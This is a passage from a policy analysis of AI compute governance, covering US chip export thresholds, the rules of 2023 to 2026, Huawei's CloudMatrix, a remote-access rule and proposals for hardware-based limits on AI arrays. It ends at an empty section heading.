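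These developers also have dependencies. A Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports several of them, and American export rules limit their access to chips. They may also rely on the closed models they compete with, through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. US security agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 in this way to train K3. According to Mozilla's report, this claim has been asserted but not shown, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. If distillation does matter, stronger defences against it will slow the open models down. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that their lag behind closed models could grow to nine months.

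A user with a downloaded Qwen model is less exposed to these problems than a customer of a closed service. The model keeps working if Alibaba stops publishing, and the user can switch to GPT-OSS or Gemma, probably with some loss of quality. The user still depends on these firms for future improvements.

### Will the market stay concentrated?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that a few companies control each layer of the hardware behind AI, from chip design and manufacturing to cloud services. Smaller developers have to buy from these companies, often while competing with them. The institute therefore sees access to computing as a source of market power, which a company can extend from one layer to the next.

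Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several. They reason that training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs little, and the same model can do many kinds of work. A company with many customers can therefore spread the training cost across more customers than a small rival can. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among models behind the frontier.

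The counterargument is that open weights and falling prices keep eroding the leaders' advantage. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one period to the next, and in the latest it was 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5 and six for GPT-5.2. Open models had still not caught up, because the closed developers had released better models by then, but the result shows how quickly an advantage loses its value. Mozilla estimates that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

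Sales so far fit Vipra and Korinek's division of the market quite well. According to Mozilla, open models account for roughly a third of use but only 4% of revenue, which means closed models earn about 12 times as much per token. Buyers pay far more for what only the leaders can supply than for what several companies can. The prediction of a natural monopoly fits less well, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete at the frontier. Mozilla also found that 73% of large companies had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, so at least 30% must use both.

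Falling prices make it easier to leave a particular provider, but they also weaken the financial case for owning a machine. At $0.40 per million tokens, someone who uses 100,000 tokens a day pays about $15 a year. A computer with 128 GB of memory costs thousands of dollars, which that user could never recover in saved fees. They would have to value privacy, or a model that no one can withdraw, enough to pay the difference.

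## Setting limits on single chips

A government that wants to restrict AI computing can start with individual chips, because an exporter can check a chip's data sheet against a list of thresholds before shipping it. The United States has done this since October 2022, mainly to limit what China can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, sets the thresholds, and companies need a licence to export chips that exceed them. The bureau has changed what it measures several times, usually after manufacturers redesigned chips to stay within the rules.

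### Total processing performance

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Speeds that assume sparsity don't count, and if a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them. Nvidia's H200 does 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

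TPP does not measure memory performance. IFP, an American policy institute, notes that the H100 and H200 contain the same logic die and differ only in their HBM. Both therefore have a TPP of 15,832, although the H200 reads its memory 43% faster. The speed formula gives a maximum of 69 tokens per second for a single user of Model A on one H200, compared with 48 on an H100.

TPP is therefore a poor guide to decode performance. During decode, GPUs use only a single-digit percentage of their arithmetic speed, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026). Chip designers can take advantage of this. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for the best designs that the American limits still allowed, and these were 27% faster at decode but only 4% faster at prefill than an existing restricted chip. They recommend combining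 TPP with limits on a chip's architecture. In their tests, such combined measures predicted real performance within a range up to 42 times narrower than arithmetic speed alone did.

### Density, links and memory bandwidth

The bureau has used three other measures alongside TPP.

| Measure | Calculation | Chips it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Performance density | TPP ÷ area of the logic silicon in mm² | Smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful array |
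| Interconnect bandwidth | Data per second through all the chip's outside connections, in both directions | Chips suited to training in large arrays |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Data per second between the chip and its DRAM, including HBM | Chips that generate text quickly |

Density matters because TPP grows with the size of a chip. If the rule covered only large chips, a manufacturer could cut one design into four and sell the pieces, each with a quarter of the TPP but the same density.

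### Rules and redesigns since 2022

According to ICLE, another policy institute, the first controls, in October 2022, covered both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, a performance score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia kept the chip's arithmetic speed, slowed the links to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, cutting the links from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s for the Chinese version, the H800.

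Slower links were a handicap, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s. By the test in *DeepSeek-V4*, a link speed of 200 GB/s in each direction can support about 1,220 trillion operations per second, or 62% of the H800's peak on 8-bit numbers.

A year later the bureau had concluded that some chips outside the controls were nearly as good for training as those inside. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link speed from the test and introduced TPP and performance density. It set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

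| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter may notify the bureau instead |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter may notify the bureau instead |
| Below 1,600 | Any | No control under this rule |

Nvidia responded with the H20. It does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Its logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just below 3.2. The density limit raises the cost of permitted arithmetic by requiring more silicon. A chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres to meet that limit, while an H100 does the same amount of arithmetic on about 122 square millimetres of its die.

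But the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, at 4 TB/s. It could generate 57 tokens per second for one user of Model A, compared with 48 for the chip it replaced. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, because of the chip's memory and link bandwidth, but allowed sales again that summer.

#### The control on memory

In December 2024 the bureau also restricted HBM itself, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Unlike the other limits, this one restricts a component that Chinese manufacturers need for their own accelerators.

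The control on HBM covered separate memory stacks but exempted chips that already contained HBM if their arithmetic was slow enough. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, describe how suppliers exploited this exemption. One company attached HBM to a cheap logic chip and shipped the package to China, where buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. Patel and colleagues suspect that the supplier chose weak solder to make removal easy. Chinese companies had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the control began.

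The control has still had a clear effect. Epoch AI describes HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026 and expects the stock of foreign HBM to run out this year. Huawei now makes two versions of its Ascend 950 with the same logic, and so the same TPP of about 8,000. The 950PR, meant for prefill, uses slower memory that reads at 1.6 TB/s, while the 950DT, meant for decode, uses the scarce HBM and reads at 4 TB/s.

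#### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports to China and Macau. Officials previously refused licences by default for any controlled chip. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth | Below both limits |
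|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The limits lie just above the MI325X, and the bureau names that chip and the H200 as examples, so it probably started from the products it was willing to allow. Nvidia had also hoped to sell China the B30A, roughly half a B300. Its bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s would be within the limits, but its TPP of about 27,000 would exceed them.

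A chip within both limits must still meet conditions unrelated to its design. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers, that the buyer is not military, and that the buyer will control remote access. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Quantity is now limited too, since the total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that product delivered to American customers.

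### The rules in December 2026

The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, and the HBM control and the January policy on licences for China remain in force. Before November 2026, the licence requirement covered about 40 countries and any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), uses the same chip categories. Link speed no longer determines whether a chip needs a licence, but exporters must report it when they apply under the January policy.

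China's restrictions now limit sales of the H200 more than American ones do. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing has restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them. The American government never approved the newer Blackwell chips for China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

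Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, so Beijing is keeping out computing power equal to about two thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei presented the CloudMatrix 384 in 2025 as an alternative to Nvidia's NVL72 rack. It joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, each less than a third as fast at arithmetic as the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's rack. The system fills 16 racks, 12 with 32 chips each and four with switches. Copper cables can't carry fast signals between so many racks, so Huawei uses optical links with 6,912 transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Each chip can send 400 GB/s to any other, compared with 900 GB/s in the NVL72.

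The table compares it with the NVL72 built from GB200s. A petaflop here is a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity. The power figures are the most commonly cited estimates for complete systems.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic | about 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
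| Arithmetic per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 0.31 |
| Power per chip | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW | 0.72 |

The difference in efficiency follows from the second and third rows:

- CloudMatrix: 559 kW ÷ 300 petaflops = 1.86 kW per petaflop
- NVL72: 145 kW ÷ 180 petaflops = 0.81 kW per petaflop
- 1.86 ÷ 0.81 = 2.3

Huawei's system therefore needs about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's to do the same arithmetic. Patel and colleagues give a figure of 2.5 because they put the power use of Huawei's system at 4.1 times that of Nvidia's.

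The gap is probably smaller for running models. CloudMatrix has 3.6 times the memory of the NVL72, and because it has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, it uses only about 1.8 times as much power per unit of bandwidth. However, peak figures overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) cites DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its TPP is about 80% as high. If Nvidia's newer chips came as close to their peak as the H100 does, the 2.3-fold gap in power per unit of arithmetic would grow to about threefold.

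Customers outside China also face a legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the US government presumes in its guidance that anyone who uses a 910C without authorisation, in any country, is breaking export rules.

### Chip limits or weaker factories?

CloudMatrix shows that a buyer can make up for weak chips with more chips and more electricity. It is less useful as evidence about limits per chip, because those limits did not shape Huawei's 910C, which the company had good reason to make faster. The 910C's total processing performance (TPP) is about 12,500, more than twice the 4,800 at which an American chip needs an export licence.

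Manufacturing limited Huawei's AI chips. Patel and colleagues report that the vast majority of 910Cs contain 7-nanometre TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through another company despite sanctions. Huawei's Chinese supplier, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced production equipment because of American and allied export controls. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

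Comparing Nvidia's older and newer chips gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its last 7-nanometre chip, the A100 of 2020, did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 W, or 1.28 kW per petaflop. A chip in the NVL72 does 2.5 petaflops at up to 1.2 kW, or 0.48 kW per petaflop. The A100 needed 2.7 times as much power for the same arithmetic, a larger gap than the one between CloudMatrix and the NVL72. Nvidia's designs also improved, so not all of the difference comes from manufacturing, but a chip of the A100's generation is enough to explain Huawei's poor efficiency.

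The optical links account for much less. Even at 10 W each, the 6,912 transceivers would use 69 kW, an eighth of the system's total power, though the switches add to that. Without the transceivers, the efficiency gap would still be about twofold. In 2022 Nvidia announced a system of 256 H100s with optical links, then dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had fewer alternatives, and Patel and colleagues argue that electricity is plentiful in China while advanced chips are not.

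American policy still contributed to this, because controls on factories and equipment weakened the 910C, while limits on finished chips created demand for it by keeping the NVL72 out of China. Comparing the H20 with the H200 better isolates the effect of a per-chip limit, because both are Nvidia chips with the same logic die. The next table shows how many of each would match CloudMatrix in arithmetic and, roughly, in memory bandwidth. Its power figures include only the chips' rated power, which is 700 W for each H200 and 400 W for each H20.

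| Target | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 petaflops | 303 chips, 212 kW | 2,027 chips, 811 kW |
| 1,200 TB/s of memory bandwidth | 250 chips, 175 kW | 300 chips, 120 kW |

For training, the TPP limit makes the array almost seven times as large and increases its power use nearly fourfold. For decode, it requires 20% more chips and may save electricity. A per-chip limit therefore pushes the restricted buyer towards larger arrays only for work that depends on the quantity it restricts. A strict limit on memory bandwidth would push the buyer towards larger arrays for decode too.

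Mild limits on single chips may increase an array's size more than its cost. IFP estimates that a training array of B30As would need about twice as many chips as one of B300s with the same total arithmetic and bandwidth, but would cost only about 20% more. A government could easily cover that difference with a subsidy.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, continues the trend. Planned for late 2026, it will join up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, each with a lower TPP than the 910C. Unlike in CloudMatrix, distant chips will have to share slower connections, so performance will depend heavily on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips. Some of Huawei's growth in array size would probably have happened without the restrictions, since companies that don't face them are building larger arrays too. Nvidia plans to link 576 GPUs in 2028, and Google's training pods already hold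 9,600 chips.

An owner of Ascend chips also does not need the full array to run a model. One 910C, with 128 GB of memory, can hold Model A, and four can barely hold Model B.

### How many systems Huawei can build

McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, replies that impressive systems matter little if Huawei can make only a few. McGuire multiplied each chip's TPP by estimated production and found that, even on assumptions considered very generous to Huawei, Huawei's output was 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

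Newer estimates support the conclusion, though McGuire's main production forecast was too low. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025. This matches McGuire's generous case, which was twice the highest public estimate at the time. It expects 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between McGuire's main and generous cases. Nvidia's output of computing power has also grown, to 23 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, so Huawei's share is still below 4%.

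Counting TPP alone somewhat understates Huawei's capacity for inference. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied entirely on Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and still only 3.2% in memory bandwidth.

The shortage of chips also limits how much extra electricity China uses. McGuire's generous case includes 1.8 million 910Cs, enough for about 4,700 CloudMatrix systems. These systems would draw about 2.6 GW, compared with 1.1 GW for NVL72 racks with the same arithmetic throughput. Although large for one site, the extra 1.5 GW is small for a country. Patel and colleagues say that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole United States grid.

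### Chips that a memory limit misses

The January 2026 bandwidth limit counts only DRAM bandwidth. A chip that keeps its parameters in SRAM or in its wiring can have a DRAM bandwidth of zero, however fast it generates text. Whether it falls within the limits then depends only on its TPP.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU does 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 9,600. It needs a licence but is below both January limits. The bandwidth limit covers only DRAM, and the LPU reads its SRAM at 150 TB/s, 23 times that limit. The rule's summary requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the LPU was not. The amended regulation omits that condition, so it is uncertain how officials would treat an application.

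Groq's first chip shows how poorly TPP reflects what a chip can do alone. *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024) reports that it performs more than 1 trillion operations per second per square millimetre and has a die of 25 by 29 millimetres. If those are 8-bit operations, its TPP is at least 5,800 and its density at least 8, so it exceeds the 2023 thresholds. Yet holding Model A takes 305 of these chips, while the model fits on a single H20, which is below those thresholds.

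Cerebras' CS-4, which uses a wafer-sized chip, does about 31,000 trillion operations per second. Even if these were only 4-bit operations, its TPP would be 124,000, six times the January limit. A TPP limit easily covers this design because the chip is so large.

Taalas's HC1, a hard-wired chip, is much harder to classify. Generating 17,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 272 trillion operations per second. TPP uses the bit length of the longer number in each multiplication. HC1's parameters have 3 or 6 bits, but the numbers they are multiplied by may have more.

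| If the longer number has | TPP | Density | Result under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | about 2,200 | 2.7 | No control |
| 16 bits | about 4,400 | 5.3 | Exporter may notify the bureau instead |
| 16 bits, with a peak twice as high | about 8,700 | 10.7 | Licence |

The last row allows for the chip being able to serve more than one conversation at its full speed, so it is unclear from the published specifications whether the HC1 needs a licence. But a manufacturer could stay out of the controls by slowing such a chip down. At half speed, the 16-bit case in the second row would also need no licence, and the user would still get 8,500 tokens per second. However, TPP also exaggerates what the HC1 can do, since the chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B and cannot train anything.

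The 2023 thresholds refer to chips with "digital processing units", so they may not cover analogue memristor chips. This gap does not matter yet because those chips are still too small.

A separate rule gives some protection against unusual designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explains that factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips exceed the threshold. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, the bureau has approved the chip's designer. This check depends on who is involved in making the chip and does not require measuring its memory.

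**Local devices.** Most shared-memory computers are far below every TPP threshold. The graphics cores of Apple's M4 Max do fewer than 20 trillion operations per second, so their TPP would be below 640 even with 32-bit numbers. The 2023 rule also exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The fastest gaming cards exceed that limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China with about 4,700. The TPP limits therefore don't stop a Chinese office from buying a desktop that runs Model A by itself, but a company that wants to train a large model has to use many more chips or seek a licence for better ones.

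## Setting limits on whole arrays

Even with limits on single chips, a buyer can combine many weaker chips into a strong array, and a company that is barred from buying a restricted chip can rent time on one in another country. Regulators therefore also measure whole arrays, usually by aggregate TPP, the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips in a group. Splitting a design into smaller chips doesn't change that sum, so it doesn't get around a rule that counts every chip.

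| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Threshold | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Machines at one site with fast links between them | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025: national allocation | Chips sent to one country in the middle tier, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | about 50,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025: small orders | Chips sent to one customer in a year | 26.9 million TPP | about 1,700 |
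| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Computing power that data centres give to restricted companies | 12 million TPP | 758 |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Chips in one place or working together | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |

The executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, only required owners of very large arrays to report them. The export rules require a licence above their thresholds. The range in the order's row depends on whether the H100 works with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

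### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule revised the controls on chips and added one on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo remained shut out, and every other country got a national allocation. According to BIS guidance, every licensed shipment counted against the host country's allocation unless the buyer had an approval and an allocation of its own.

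The rule also limited where companies could build. Large operators from the top tier, a group of 19 countries, could get a general approval, but BIS would have required them to keep at least 75% of their aggregate TPP in those countries. Small buyers could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception.

None of this took effect. The Trump administration first suspended the rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and BIS formally ended it in November 2026. This removed the country tiers, the control on model parameters, the exception for small orders and the special approval for data centres (National Law Review, 2026).

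### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them. According to an analysis in National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as a result, and data centres there sold computing time to China.

BIS answered with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which was published in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026 and took effect the same day (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

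An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. One H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit.

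| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Their combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | about 3,640 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | about 3,440 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | about 1,780 TB/s |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | about 140,000 | 86 | about 1,890 TB/s |

The first three chip counts come from National Law Review. The last follows from the Vera Rubin GPU's speed of about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. One NVL72 rack of these GPUs is just below the limit, at about 10 million, and two racks exceed it.

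Like the TPP of a single chip, aggregate TPP doesn't account for memory. A customer at the limit gets about twice as much memory bandwidth from H200s as from B300s, so it can generate far more text with them. Chips too weak to need a licence don't seem to count towards the limit, since WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the sum of the advanced chips and the listed equipment that contains them.

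An array of this size is also hard to tell apart from any other server room from outside. The 758 H200s draw about 530 kW, or roughly 0.7 to 1.1 MW with the rest of the data centre. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 MW. The new rule covers arrays about a tenth as large.

#### Linked data centres

The 12 million can add up across several sites. The rule counts "linked data centers" as one if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if the link is digital rather than physical. Holland & Knight describes these as separate sites operating as a single pool.

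The 2023 executive order covered only machines in the same data centre, so this is a real change. A training run spread over several campuses would very probably count as linked, because it is one shared workload even if the sites exchange updates only every few hours. Inference fits the definition less well because each request is independent of the others.

A second test applies to data centres of any size. BIS now says that a control from 2023 always covered chips for a data centre in which a restricted company uses more than 50% of the computing power. A data centre with 100 H200s, rented mostly to one Chinese customer, is far below 12 million TPP but still falls under the 2023 control. BIS advises companies that broke the control to report themselves. National Law Review's longer analysis treats this reading as retroactive, because BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce AI model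 limits that would have restricted such rentals.

#### Customer checks and exemptions

The exporter must find out who rents the chips from the data centre it supplies, and must obtain the data centre's checks on those customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Indirect use counts too. Holland & Knight give the example of a permitted customer that rents the chips to train a model for a restricted company, or to supply a model to one.

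A data centre that starts renting to restricted companies above the threshold after the chips are delivered needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. All the computing the data centre does for restricted companies must be for these systems, and the exporter has to file a report with BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The same GPUs can do either job, so the number of chips doesn't show whether a data centre qualifies, and the exemption depends on knowing what the customer runs.

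#### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such rentals. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the House of Representatives passed one version, which stalled in the Senate, and later passed a revised one. WilmerHale notes that the bill is still not law and doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) states that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

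#### Where the rule pushes computing

The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have never been exported. It would not stop a Chinese company that loses its rented capacity in Malaysia from renting the same type of chip in Texas.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. It exempts recipients with an American parent, as long as the supplier files monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for pre-approved companies. A Malaysian university that wants one server with eight H200s therefore now needs a licence, unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies, while an American cloud company in the same country can install thousands without one. Large operators can also spread the cost of the customer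 checks over many more chips. The rule therefore favours concentration in American hands, both in where machines are located and in who owns them, but it does little to change who makes the chips or who controls the models.

### Building the limit into hardware

Export rules rely on paperwork, and the seller cannot track a chip after it ships. Researchers have proposed building the limit into the chip or placing inspectors near it.

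#### Fixed sets of chips

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes one way to limit the size of arrays. Each chip would belong to a fixed set and could exchange data at full speed only with other chips in that set. An owner could use the set but not join it to others to build a large array. The aim was to find chips that a government could safely exempt from export controls.

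The size of the set determines what the owner can do. Eight H100s can hold Model B, and the most recent services described earlier run on groups of 4 to 32 chips, so a limit of 32 chips per set would restrict inference providers only slightly. Training a leading model across many sets would be far harder. Training methods that exchange updates rarely would weaken this barrier, so the chips would also need a limit on slow traffic leaving the set.

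A limit on outgoing data looks feasible for text. Eight H100s running Model A write at most about 17,000 tokens per second, which at 4 bytes per token is only 0.5 Mbit/s. A training run like Covenant-72B sends a compressed update of about 2 GB after every 20 minutes of training, and at 1 Mbit/s each update would take over four hours to send. The limit would not affect loading a new model, which is incoming traffic. A service that produces images or video needs much more bandwidth and would not fit under the same limit.

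#### Flexible guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes putting a small security processor beside the accelerator in a tamper-resistant case. The processor would monitor the data going in and out and block work that breaks the current rules. These rules could change after the chip is sold, and might, for example, limit the number of operations in one training run or the number of chips that take part.

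This would let a government regulate one use without restricting the owner's other work, which a limit based on the number of chips cannot do. But whoever can change the rules gains power over every chip that carries the device. Petrie and colleagues want several parties to approve each change, which helps only if those parties are independent. Nobody has yet shown that such a casing can withstand tampering by a state with a good laboratory.

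Chipmakers already resist simpler devices. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. The American chip industry's association opposes it as a mandate for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). Its objection is unsurprising, since its members would have to pay for the mechanisms, but it applies more strongly to a device that has to determine what a chip is computing.

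Chips sold before such a requirement would become less of an obstacle as newer chips are added. If total arithmetic capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, the older chips would make up 38% of capacity after one year and 15% after two.

#### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would have to put every array above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared building and let inspectors monitor it.

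Sixteen H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000. Exceeding that limit takes 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards or about 400 laptops with an M4 Max, so home users today are far below it. Small organisations are closer. Two Vera Rubin GPUs, the fewest that can hold Model B, have a combined TPP of about 280,000 and would need monitoring. Six RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards can hold the same model at roughly a fifth of the limit. Two offices running the same model could therefore be treated differently because one had bought newer chips.

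| Proposal | What it measures | Who bears the burden | Where consumer devices stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets | Which chips exchange data at full speed | Chipmakers, and owners who want to enlarge an array | Free to sell if they cannot join a large set |
| Flexible guarantees | Whatever the current rules require, such as operations per training run | Makers and owners of data-centre accelerators | Outside the scheme |
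| Draft treaty | Total TPP in one place or working together | Governments, and anyone above 16 H100-equivalents | Below the threshold, except in large groups |

### Why oversight favours large arrays

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why governments can steer AI through its hardware. Inspectors can find a large array by its size and power use. Suppliers can withhold chips, which is impossible with an idea or a file. Regulators can count chips, and only a few companies make them.

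How well this works depends on the threshold. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, would fill 460 arrays of 50,000 chips, about 30,000 arrays at the November rule's threshold, or 1.4 million at the treaty's. An agency could inspect 460 sites but not 1.4 million, so the treaty has governments gather the chips into declared buildings. A government that wants to watch smaller arrays therefore has a stronger reason to prefer concentrated computing.

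Critics regard that as a danger in itself. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that licensing and surveillance would leave the strongest models to the companies and governments that can meet the conditions, with everyone else unable to study such models, compete with them or defend against their misuse. The November rule gives this argument some support, since it exempts American-owned recipients regardless of what they use the chips for.

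Supporters of oversight reply that batching, the cost of training and the small number of chip suppliers have already concentrated computing without help from regulators. They add that a duty to report large arrays falls mainly on the companies that critics worry about. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that control over computing can concentrate power, and recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and ordinary computers from oversight.

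That is a good answer for a threshold of 50,000 chips, which no university or hospital comes near, but it weakens over time if the threshold is fixed. Reaching twelve million TPP took 758 chips of the H200's generation and takes 86 of the newest. A Vera Rubin GPU already equals almost nine H100s by TPP. If chips keep improving 1.6-fold a year, a single chip will pass the treaty's limit little more than a year after Rubin. A regulator can raise the threshold, but then more powerful arrays go unmonitored.

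Another argument for overseeing the largest arrays is that new and possibly dangerous abilities should appear there first, where a government can notice them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that better chips and methods let small users match what the leaders could do before, while the leaders use the same improvements to go further. Governments would have little time to prepare, however, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

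Oversight therefore conflicts only mildly with dispersal at high thresholds, but the conflict becomes severe as thresholds fall. A government can find out who is training the next leading model without regulating small owners. To control who runs existing models, it would have to regulate computers in offices and eventually homes.

### Which uses would escape first

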